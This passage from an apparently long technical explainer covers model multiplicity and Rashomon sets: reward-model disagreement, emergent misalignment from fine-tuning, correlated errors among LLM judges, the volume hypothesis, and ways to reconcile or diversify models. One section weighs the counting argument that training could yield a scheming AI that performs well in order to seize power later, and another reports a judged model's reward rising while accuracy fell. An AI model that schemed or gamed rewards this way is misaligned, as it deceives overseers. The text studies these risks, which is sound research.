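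Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, which suggests that a reward model without this bias could have fit the data about as well. If so, the Rashomon set contains such a model, but training with new seeds did not produce one. Comparing copies of a model reveals the errors that vary between them but misses the errors they share, as with the CoinRun agents that all ran past the coin.

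### Later tests of reward models

Retraining only a small part of the network can also change the scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared a frozen language model and differed only in the final layer that computes the score. Their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4. Part of that variance could be harmless, since adding a constant to all of one model's scores does not change how it ranks responses.

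A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built on. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rate text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for differences in preference data. Different language models used as judges may still make similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four models from different developers judged a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and the average of their verdicts served as its reward. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while its reward kept rising.

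Disagreement within an ensemble can also be a poor predictor of its members' errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which disagreement was only weakly related to error. Asking people to label the cases with the most disagreement worked no better than asking them to label cases chosen at random.

### Language models trained from different seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied how copies of a language model grow alike or apart during pretraining. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. They compared two copies' probabilities in the same context by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the basis of Rashomon Capacity, and averaged it over pairs of copies and over 4,662 positions in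 held-out text. They used five copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The divergence went through four phases:

| Training steps | Divergence between copies | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Very little, so all tokens remain about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
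| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the preceding words |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | To make better use of earlier text |

Prediction error fell throughout, even while the copies' predictions diverged. This can happen when copies improve in different contexts. For example, if two copies start with the same poor guesses in two contexts and each learns the right answer in a different one, both become more accurate but now disagree in both contexts.

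In the last phase, copies of larger models became similar again faster, while copies of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. Copies agreed closely on common tokens and function words such as "the", but ended further apart on rare tokens than they were before training.

### What next-token agreement implies about objectives

Two language models that gave the same probabilities in every possible context would behave identically, and any objective that explained one would explain the other equally well. Measured agreement is much weaker evidence, because it is an average over a particular kind of text.

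For example, suppose two models agree exactly on 999 tokens out of 1,000. The remaining token determines whether a dangerous request is carried out, and one model gives "yes" a probability of 99% while the other gives it 1%. Their average divergence is about 0.0045, using natural logarithms. In a second pair, every token is a choice between two options, and one model always gives the likelier option a probability of 70% while the other gives it 60%. Their average divergence is about 0.022. By this measure the first pair is nearly five times as close, even though its models make opposite decisions about the dangerous request.

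Held-out text also comes from the same source as the training text, so it rarely shows what a model would do as an agent with unfamiliar tools, or after further training. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues took language models pretrained in the same way and trained them further on the same human choices, and the resulting reward models favoured different responses. Even perfect agreement between models would not establish which objective they share, because many reward functions fit any one policy.

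### Fine-tuning data that fit two rules

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Suppose the dataset contains only questions about money, each answered with reckless advice. "Give bad advice about money" and "give bad advice about anything" fit these data equally well, so even setting ε = 0 does not separate them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

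*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution easier to reach than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, which control how much the weights change at each step. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects. The differences shrank as they added test questions, so they found no meaningful alternative.

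This search could easily have missed a narrow solution. Changing the schedule yields only a few of the models that fit the data, and the runs may all have ended near the same minimum. The comparison also ignored any run that behaved better but had a slightly higher loss, though such a run could still be within the tolerance of a Rashomon set.

The division into "narrow" and "broad" may also be too simple. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. Harmful answers became less common as distance increased (average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset). Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. In one model, the internal direction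 associated with misalignment was similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice (cosine similarity of 0.77) but unrelated after training on insecure code (−0.04). These results are more consistent with a behaviour that spreads to similar prompts than with a single new goal of causing harm.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting, a behaviour learned in fine-tuning on a hard task spread further when pretraining had included more examples of that behaviour. On an easy task, the number of these examples made almost no difference.

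### Correct answers that teach the wrong rule

Emergent misalignment is an imperfect example of goal misgeneralization, because its training answers are themselves harmful. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by fine-tuning four models, with three to eight billion parameters, on answers that were appropriate in their context. They then asked the models about situations where the same behaviour would be wrong. The table shows the share of answers that an automated judge rated as misaligned, as a range across the four models.

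| Training answers | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex for breeding | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping or sharing research data | Privacy of personal data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The rules "select by sex when breeding animals" and "select by sex" both fit the first dataset. The models moved towards the second, broader rule, though in most cases they still answered fewer than half the test questions according to it. The problem hardly spread further, and the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment never exceeded 2%, so a general safety test could miss it.

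Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples on research data did not reliably help, but adding correct answers about the affected subject did. Similarly, placing a few coins away from the end of the level helped in CoinRun. In both cases, the competing rules gave different answers on the useful examples.

### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

Models that share their mistakes disagree less, as the Catalan scoring systems did, so measured multiplicity can fall even if accuracy stays the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures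 were 42% and 13%. Agreement on wrong answers was higher among more accurate models, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

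Two models with 90% accuracy on yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agreed on 94%, their similarity, which is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible, would be 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The paper calculates that n judges with an average error correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, or 1.4 for these three. The errors of two copies of a small open model that differed only in seed were less correlated, at 0.36 to 0.39.

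### Difficulty and wrong labels

Some of this similarity may come from differences in how hard the questions are. Suppose half the questions are so easy that two models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the others right, independently. Both have 80% accuracy, so the simplest baseline predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. The actual figure is 76%, even though neither model's errors on a given question depend on the other's.

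Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data behind Kim and colleagues' results, adjusting for question difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases agreement fell slightly below the expected level. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared misconception would look hard. The estimates also depended on which models were included. When they started with only OpenAI's models and added others, the estimated similarity among OpenAI's models rose. They conclude that the data cannot settle which explanation is right for one of the two leaderboards, though they found real clustering by developer and model family in the other.

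Hossain and colleagues partly avoided this circularity by estimating difficulty from weaker models. The average correlation among six frontier models rose only from 0.465 to 0.467. This method may miss questions that are hard only for strong models, and it does not correct for errors in the answer key, which matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and the judges are truly right on 96% of pairs, with independent errors. Each judge would then score about 92%, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, because they would all be marked wrong for the same right answers. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so wrong labels made up a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

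Some comparisons do not find close similarity between models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of a Claude model and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, although most of the other models were strongly correlated. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* compares 50 language models on six prediction tasks and finds that they fall between complete uniformity and wide disagreement.

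When models share errors, their agreement is weak evidence that they have learned what their designers intended. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. No one could have told from the models' answers alone which majorities were wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise recognized the excess of lists by comparing the trained models' responses with those that people had preferred, because disagreement between the reward models did not reveal it.

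## Whether the size of the set predicts which model training finds

The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues all came to score lists more highly, although the Rashomon set probably contained models that did not. Knowing what is in the set is not enough to predict which member training will return. The kind of model that fills most of the set is the most likely result only if training picks good models in proportion to the measure used to compare how much of the set each kind fills. Different measures can give opposite answers about which kind fills most of it.

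### A dial with 100 positions

Suppose the hospital deletes the ten patients with conflicting readings and sets its rule with a 100-position dial. Nine positions fit the remaining records equally well. Positions 11 to 16 all produce the same ear-only rule. Positions 51, 52 and 53 produce three forehead rules with slightly different cut-offs, and no recorded reading falls between those cut-offs. Training starts at a random position and moves to the nearest one that fits, so starting positions 1 to 33 lead to the ear-only rule and the rest lead to a forehead rule.

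| Measure | Ear | Forehead |
|---|---|---|
| Different functions | 1 | 3 |
| Dial positions that fit (volume) | 6 | 3 |
| Starting positions that lead there | 33 | 67 |

Counting functions favours the forehead, while measuring volume favours the ear. Training runs also favour the forehead, but for a reason unrelated to the count. If training always started between positions 1 and 30, it would always find the ear-only rule, even though the Rashomon set would be the same.

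The last two rows are related by

odds of learning = ratio of volumes × ratio of starts captured per position

On average, 5.5 starts lead to each ear position and 22.3 to each forehead position, so the odds in favour of the ear are (6/3) × (5.5/22.3), or about 0.49. Volume predicts which one training finds more often when the ratio of position counts is too large for the ratio of starts per position to reverse.

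### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) measured how closely training follows volume in real networks. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They repeated the training a million times on the same 10,000 images from different initial weights, stopping each run as soon as the network made no training errors. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible functions.

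They then estimated how often each function would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training images. Doing this directly would take far too long, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates very wide random networks.

The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and the two probabilities for a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already reported similar agreement for networks that learn Boolean functions.

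The agreement is a little less surprising than the number of possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were almost independent, so the probability of a whole pattern of labels is roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Two methods with similar error rates on each image will therefore give most patterns similar probabilities.

The agreement between random sampling and training also depends on clean data. When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels and used 50 test images, the functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to noise making functions differ less in volume, which leaves more room for other influences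 on training. Label noise tends to enlarge Rashomon sets, and here it also made volume a worse predictor of which member training returned.

Even with clean labels, the training procedure matters. With one common version of gradient descent, raising the number of images per step from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order because they are tiny compared with the differences in volume, which span many orders of magnitude. But which of two good models training finds may depend on these effects.

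All these experiments used yes-or-no tasks and at most 100 test cases. Doubling the number of test cases roughly squares the number of runs needed. The test cases came from the same source as the training data, so the experiments do not show whether training and random sampling agree about unfamiliar inputs.

### Guessing until a network fits

A more direct test removes gradient descent altogether. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes such a test by Chiang and colleagues (2022). One of their methods, "Guess & Check", draws random weights until a network's training loss falls below a threshold. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent. The chance that guessing finds a given kind of solution depends only on that solution's volume, so volume was enough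 to explain good generalization on those tasks. Chiang and colleagues called this idea the volume hypothesis.

Guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of training images grows. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of labelling each training image correctly, fitting 20 images would take about a million guesses on average, and fitting 40 would take about a trillion.

A short calculation shows why guessing can generalize at all. Suppose a share V of all weight settings computes the correct function. A network that errs on more than a share t of cases fits n random training cases with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−nt). On average, bad networks that fit the data therefore fill less than e^(−nt) of the parameter space, while correct ones fill V. It follows that

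chance that a random well-fitting network is bad < e^(−nt) / V

With V = 10⁻⁴⁰, n = 10,000 and t = 1%, this chance is below 0.04%. A tiny share of the parameter space is enough because each new training case rules out some bad networks but no correct ones.

This helps only if V is not too small. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that V is large enough if a small network can explain the data. A large network can reproduce a small one in a vast number of ways, because many of its weights are then free to vary. If the small network has width w and depth d and the large one has width W and depth D, the error rate of a random well-fitting network is at most on the order of wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 200,000, whereas the large network has about ten million weights.

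Madhow and Wang also allow for corrupted labels, but their guarantee is then much weaker. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, their bound on the error rate is on the order of W times that share. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1% of labels wrong, this is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. They study random selection as a theoretical baseline, not as a practical way to train.

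### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose take a network trained by gradient descent and estimate the volume of the surrounding region where networks behave almost identically to it. They move away from the trained weights in a random direction until the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original network's outputs reaches 0.01, record the distance, and repeat in other directions. They measure volume under the distribution of initial weights, so the volume is the probability that a random initialization falls in the region.

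For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimate is one in 10^360,000,000, comparable to the chance of guessing every weight correctly to almost 12 decimal places.

Volume estimates based on randomly sampled directions tend to be far too low. With n parameters, each direction contributes to the volume in proportion to the nth power of the distance the region extends in that direction. If n = 1,000, a direction in which the region extends 10% farther contributes about 10⁴¹ times as much, so a few rare directions can account for almost the whole volume, and a random sample usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose use the optimizer's records to sample more often in directions where the loss is likely to be flat. This raises the estimates, but they do not know how close the new estimates are to the true volume.

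They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one trained normally and the other "poisoned" by also rewarding it for failing on a set of held-out images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training and fell below it only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

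This is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but it compares only two regions rather than the total volume of each kind of network. Many small regions could together be larger than one big region, and nobody counted the regions of each kind. A large region can also be hard to reach, as in the dial example.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of the hypothesis is probably false. It holds that training samples weights exactly in proportion to their initial probability and their fit. Their counterexample is a bowl-shaped loss that is ten times as steeply curved in one direction as in another, with the initial weights spread equally in both. Sampling by fit alone would make the final spread about three times narrower in the steep direction, but after one unit of time, gradient descent makes it e⁹, or about 8,000, times narrower. They find it more plausible that the chance of training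 ending in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, even if weights within each region are not sampled that way.

### The counting argument about goals

Some researchers reason in a similar way about the goals of future AI systems. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether an AI might do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He sets out a counting argument for expecting scheming.

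Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal: gold coins, something that almost always accompanies them in training, or the reward itself. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness in the distant future, because almost any long-term goal could be a reason to do well now and gain power later. If this strategy works, all these goals belong to the training-compatible goal set, since doing well in training is the best way to achieve each of them. The models that do well therefore include more schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

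Carlsmith does not accept this "strict" version as it stands, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select each individual model. Whole kinds of model may differ in ways that affect which one training selects. He compares this to predicting where Bob will eat in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio hardly matters. Carlsmith adds that there are infinitely many possible goals, so the argument needs a measure instead of a count.

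He gives more weight to a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is trained with standard methods and understands its situation. That figure also reflects other arguments, including some about the path training takes.

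### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. There are more ways to overfit than to generalize, because a network that overfits can do anything on new cases, while one that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function.

One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training problems perfectly. Almost none of them get half of the other problems right, yet the trained network generalized to new problems. In practice, wider networks also generalize at least as well as narrower ones, although by the same counting argument they should do worse because they can compute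 more functions that generalize badly.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained bad networks, which had near-perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary gradient descent passed close to many such networks but reached one that scored 98.5%.

They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour any. They also argue that a goal is a way of describing patterns in an AI's behaviour, not a separate slot that training could fill with anything. They therefore see little sense in counting goals as if training first picked one and then built a policy to serve it. They put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

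### Which measure the argument needs

Defenders of the counting argument reply that it should count parameter settings or programs, not functions. Suppose a network's weights hold 1,000 bits. If a general rule for addition takes 100 of them, the other 900 can have any value, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings compute the rule. If memorizing the training answers takes 600 bits, the other 400 could determine the answers to new problems in up to 2⁴⁰⁰ ways. There are then up to 2⁴⁰⁰ memorizing functions for the one general rule, but 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many settings compute the rule as memorize. When it counts settings, the argument correctly predicts generalization, for essentially the reason Madhow and Wang prove.

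The same correction changes the argument about scheming. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter argues that counting and simplicity are two sides of the same coin, because a simpler specification leaves more bits free. Suppose a non-schemer needs g bits to specify its goal. A schemer can leave those bits at any value, but it needs r extra bits for the reasoning that leads it to do well in training. Schemers then outnumber non-schemers by

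2^(g − r) to 1

If g = 30, there are 1,024 schemers for every non-schemer when r = 20, and 1,024 non-schemers for every schemer when r = 40. The number of possible goals affects this ratio only through g, and nobody has measured g or r.

Carlsmith gives a reason to think g is small. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. A schemer needs these concepts too, because it has to know what its trainers want, so it saves only the parameters that would connect one of them to its goal. He guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs this saving.

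Counting parameter settings does not fully solve the problem either, because someone must still decide how to weight them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares this to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The question has no single correct answer until we specify how to choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole disc.

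One commenter objects that goals compatible with human survival would be rare under almost any measure not designed to favour them. The author replies that legs would also be rare among all possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse, yet evolution produces legs easily. A small share under many measures is therefore concerning only if the selection process resembles one of those measures. For neural networks, the distribution of initial weights is a natural measure because training starts there, but as the dial shows, the path from those weights also matters.

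### Where the comparison with overfitting breaks down

Belrose and Pope's example refutes the step from "more functions" to "more likely", but it is much weaker evidence that training avoids schemers. A network that memorizes its training data makes mistakes on ordinary new cases, so more data can rule it out. In the earlier calculation, a network with an error rate of t makes no errors on n training cases with probability (1 − t)ⁿ. But a schemer makes no mistakes on the training distribution, and neither does a CoinRun agent that always runs right if every training level has its coin at the right-hand end. For both, t is zero, so no amount of data of the same kind can rule them out. Good performance on held-out cases therefore shows that training avoids networks that memorize, but not whether it produces a network with the intended goal or one with a proxy that never conflicts with that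 goal on such cases.

The CoinRun results fit this distinction. Countless strange policies matched the training levels whether or not 2% of the coins were moved, yet moving them largely determined whether agents learned to get the coin or to run right. The number of matching functions explains neither result. Their volume might, but the studies of volume compared classifiers and a language model, not agents with different goals.

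Carlsmith points out that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 steps of gradient descent could offset this if each step halved the number of remaining goals. A step can do this only if schemers and other models differ in a way that affects training. A schemer's extra reasoning might be such a difference, because it takes time and capacity that the model could use for the task. Belrose and Pope suggest another, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. These claims about inductive bias bear on the probability of scheming more directly than any count of goals does. Neither is backed by measurements of models capable of scheming, so the evidence does not support a probability as low as 0.1%, and the number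 of possible goals does not support a high one.

For small agents, researchers can avoid the question of which measure to use by training many copies and counting the results, but this is too expensive for the largest models. Scherlis and Belrose propose working backwards from one trained network to estimate what share of initial weights would lead to a given final behaviour. This estimate would correspond to the last row of the dial's table, so it would account for both the volume of a region and how readily training reaches it.

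## Narrowing the set or choosing within it

A developer with many equally good models can collect information that rules some out, choose one by a criterion other than accuracy, or keep several and combine their predictions. The hospital could rule out the forehead-only rule with a cold-weather test, choose the ear-only rule because ear thermometers are cheaper, or use both rules and ask a nurse to examine anyone for whom they give different results.

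### Choosing by another criterion

Fairness is one criterion for choosing a model from a Rashomon set. Singh and Castillo note that a model drawn at random from the set may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory model in it. Developers can therefore reduce discrimination by searching the set, while losing little accuracy.

Hsu and colleagues propose choosing again after deployment if an attacker finds inputs that fool the current model. The developer can switch, without retraining, to another good model that those inputs do not fool. On COMPAS, more varied collections of trees protected better against such attacks, but they also let anyone who saw the whole collection reconstruct the training data more accurately. A single small tree reveals little about the data, and each additional tree reveals more.

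Whether a developer narrows the set or chooses within it, they need a way to test for the desired property. Testing an agent's goal requires levels like those in CoinRun where the coin has been moved.

### Reconciling conflicting predictions

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) edit models' predictions until the predictions mostly agree. They trained several kinds of classifier, kept the 25 with the lowest squared error on a validation set, and tried three corrections, separately and together.

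Outlier correction finds records where the models' average prediction strongly favors a different label from the recorded one. It flips those labels in the training data before retraining, and replaces those in the validation data with the models' average probability. This helps if the recorded labels are wrong. But every rule in the hospital example is wrong about the same 50 patients, and if the models assigned high probability to those wrong predictions, this step would replace correct diagnoses with incorrect ones.

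Local patching adjusts one model at a time. For each new case, it finds similar validation cases (the nearest five in the experiments) and subtracts the model's predictions from the actual outcomes. If a large enough majority of the differences have the same sign, it shifts the new prediction by the average of the differences in that majority, unless this would increase the squared error on the neighbours. The shift can overshoot. Suppose a model gives a new patient and all five neighbours a 50% risk of infection, and four of the neighbours turn out to be infected. The four positive differences average 0.5, so the patch raises the new patient's risk to 100%, although only 80% of the neighbours were infected. The patch is still allowed because it reduces the squared error on the neighbours from 0.25 to 0.20.

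Pairwise reconciliation builds on an argument by Roth and colleagues (2023). If two models give the same group of people different average risks, at most one of them can match the group's true rate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the pairs of models whose predictions on the validation cases differ most, and take them one at a time.
2. Separate the cases where the first model's prediction is clearly higher from those where it is clearly lower, and keep the larger group. Skip the pair if this group is too small.
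3. Find which of the two models has the larger squared error on the group.
4. Shift that model's predictions for the group by w(y − f) + (1 − w)(c − f). Here f is its average prediction for the group, y is the share of the group with the outcome, c is the original average prediction of all 25 models, and w is a weight between 0 and 1.
5. Keep the shift only if it reduces the model's squared error on the group by a minimum amount. If it does, apply the same shift to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction.

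The procedure repeats until the models nearly agree, no shift passes the check, or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. Suppose 45% of a group is infected. One model gives the group an average risk of 70%, another gives it 40%, and the average across all 25 models is 50%. If the first model has the larger error and w = 0.5, its predictions shift by 0.5 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × (−0.20) = −0.225. The gap between the two models falls from 30 percentage points to 7.5.

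The table compares the corrected models with a simple average of the original 25, over ten random splits of each dataset. In each cell, the first figure is the relative change in accuracy. The second is the change in how often two models' probabilities differ by more than five percentage points.

| Prediction task | Local patching | Pairwise reconciliation | All three corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
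| Income (Adult) | −0.49%, −40% | +0.28%, −99.7% | +0.25%, −98.8% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | −1.82%, −19% | −0.73%, −99.8% | −0.74%, −99.0% |
| Moving home (Folk Mobility) | −0.80%, −21% | +0.99%, −90.5% | +0.91%, −87.7% |
| Travel time (Folk Travel) | −4.19%, −22% | +2.58%, −96.1% | +2.42%, −95.6% |

Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy, but it did not always beat simpler methods. On the travel data, using the single model with the best validation accuracy improved accuracy by 2.61%.

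Haghighat and colleagues recommend combining reconciliation with local patching, because reconciliation cannot detect a bias that all the models share. Their evidence that patching corrects such biases is weak. They measure the average absolute gap between a prediction and the outcomes of the 30 nearest validation cases, which favours extreme predictions. If 70% of those cases have an outcome of 1, a prediction of 0.7 has an average gap of 0.42, while a prediction of 1 has a gap of 0.30. A majority vote, which also pushes predictions towards 0 and 1, improved this measure more than any of their corrections did.

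### Acceptable decisions that no model finds

Even a large sample of good models may offer only a narrow choice of decisions. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies cases with fewer places than qualified people. In one example, ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places, and a model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified people and four ways to choose one of the others, so 60 selections are equally good when judged by the number of qualified people selected. With 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and 25 places, 21 of which go to qualified people, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ equally good selections.

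One study tested four ways of sampling good models on partly artificial hospital records, simulating a care programme with places for 250 of 1,000 patients. About 320 patients qualified because they would have several chronic illnesses the following year. Any selection had to leave out at least 22% of the qualified patients, but different selections could leave out different patients. Depending on the sampling method, 10% to 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any model in the sample. Two models from the sample made the same decision about a patient 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 80% for two random selections of equal quality.

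This comparison sets a very high standard. The hospital could list all the equally good selections only if it already knew who would qualify, and models trained on the same records will naturally select the same people. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers don't know who would qualify, and argue that seeing what the models miss should encourage them to collect better information.

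Some of the gap may come from poor sampling, which more varied training runs could reduce, as they did for Frohnapfel and colleagues. But better sampling cannot remove a bias that every good model shares. All the models gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, although race was not an input. Even in the least discriminatory selections each method found, the selected Black patients had 1.12 to 1.19 times as many chronic illnesses as the selected White patients. An equally good selection that favoured the sickest patients would have had a ratio of 0.86.

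Averaging the models' scores preserves such a bias. Jain and colleagues tested an alternative, a partial lottery based on a single model. With 500 places available, the 375 patients with the highest scores automatically get a place, and a weighted lottery among the next 250 fills the other 125. When 55% of patients qualified, 88.5% of the patients selected by this method were qualified, compared with about 90% for the sampled models. Two lottery draws gave a patient the same outcome 89% of the time, compared with 94% to 99% for two sampled models.

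Combining agents can also make a goal problem worse when most of them share it. Suppose each training run has a 90% chance of producing an agent that follows the proxy. A single agent then follows the intended goal 10% of the time, but a majority of five independently trained agents does so less than 1% of the time, because a vote favours the most common goal. Abstaining when the five disagree works better, since at least two have different goals in 41% of cases. If the chance of producing a proxy-following agent is 99.9%, however, their goals differ in only 0.5% of cases. The reward models that all came to favour lists had the same problem.

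### Training models to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, address shared shortcuts with a method called DivDis, which trains models to differ. It needs labelled training data and a set of unlabelled inputs from the new setting. A neural network with one shared body has several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. Training rewards the heads for being right on the labelled data and for giving unrelated answers on the unlabelled inputs. The quantity it minimizes is

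Σᵢ (loss of head i on labelled data) + a Σ over i ≠ j of I(i, j)

where a is a weight and I(i, j) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled inputs:

I(i, j) = Σ over u, v of p(u, v) log₂[p(u, v) / (p(u)p(v))]

Here p(u, v) is the share of inputs on which head i predicts u and head j predicts v. An optional third term stops a head from making the same prediction on every unlabelled input.

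Rewarding plain disagreement would not work, because one head could use the same features as another and reverse its answers. If two heads each flag half the patients, their mutual information is one bit whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero when they agree on half the patients, because then neither head's answer helps to predict the other's.

Suppose the hospital's labelled records contain no patients with conflicting readings, but the hospital also has unlabelled readings from its cold entrance. One head can learn to use the ear reading and the other the forehead reading. The hospital then diagnoses a few of the patients the heads disagree about most, and keeps the head that gets more of them right.

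Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird had water in the background and every landbird had land. DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks was 34.8% accurate, and using the same labels to choose one of the two raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both relied on the background. With four labelled examples from the new setting, DivDis did better than two other methods that used 128.

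DivDis was less successful on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the misleading feature usually but not always matched the label. It scored 55.0% on the hardest group, while another method reached 81.1% when tuned on that group's accuracy.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and Atanov, 2023) found that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to which unlabelled inputs they receive, and that training more heads does not solve the problem in practice. The formula suggests one reason. If the ear-only and forehead-only rules disagree on only 20% of patients at the entrance, and each flags half the patients, their mutual information is 0.28 bits. Training can reduce it further by moving the heads away from those two rules towards less sensible ones.

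### One human choice between two goals

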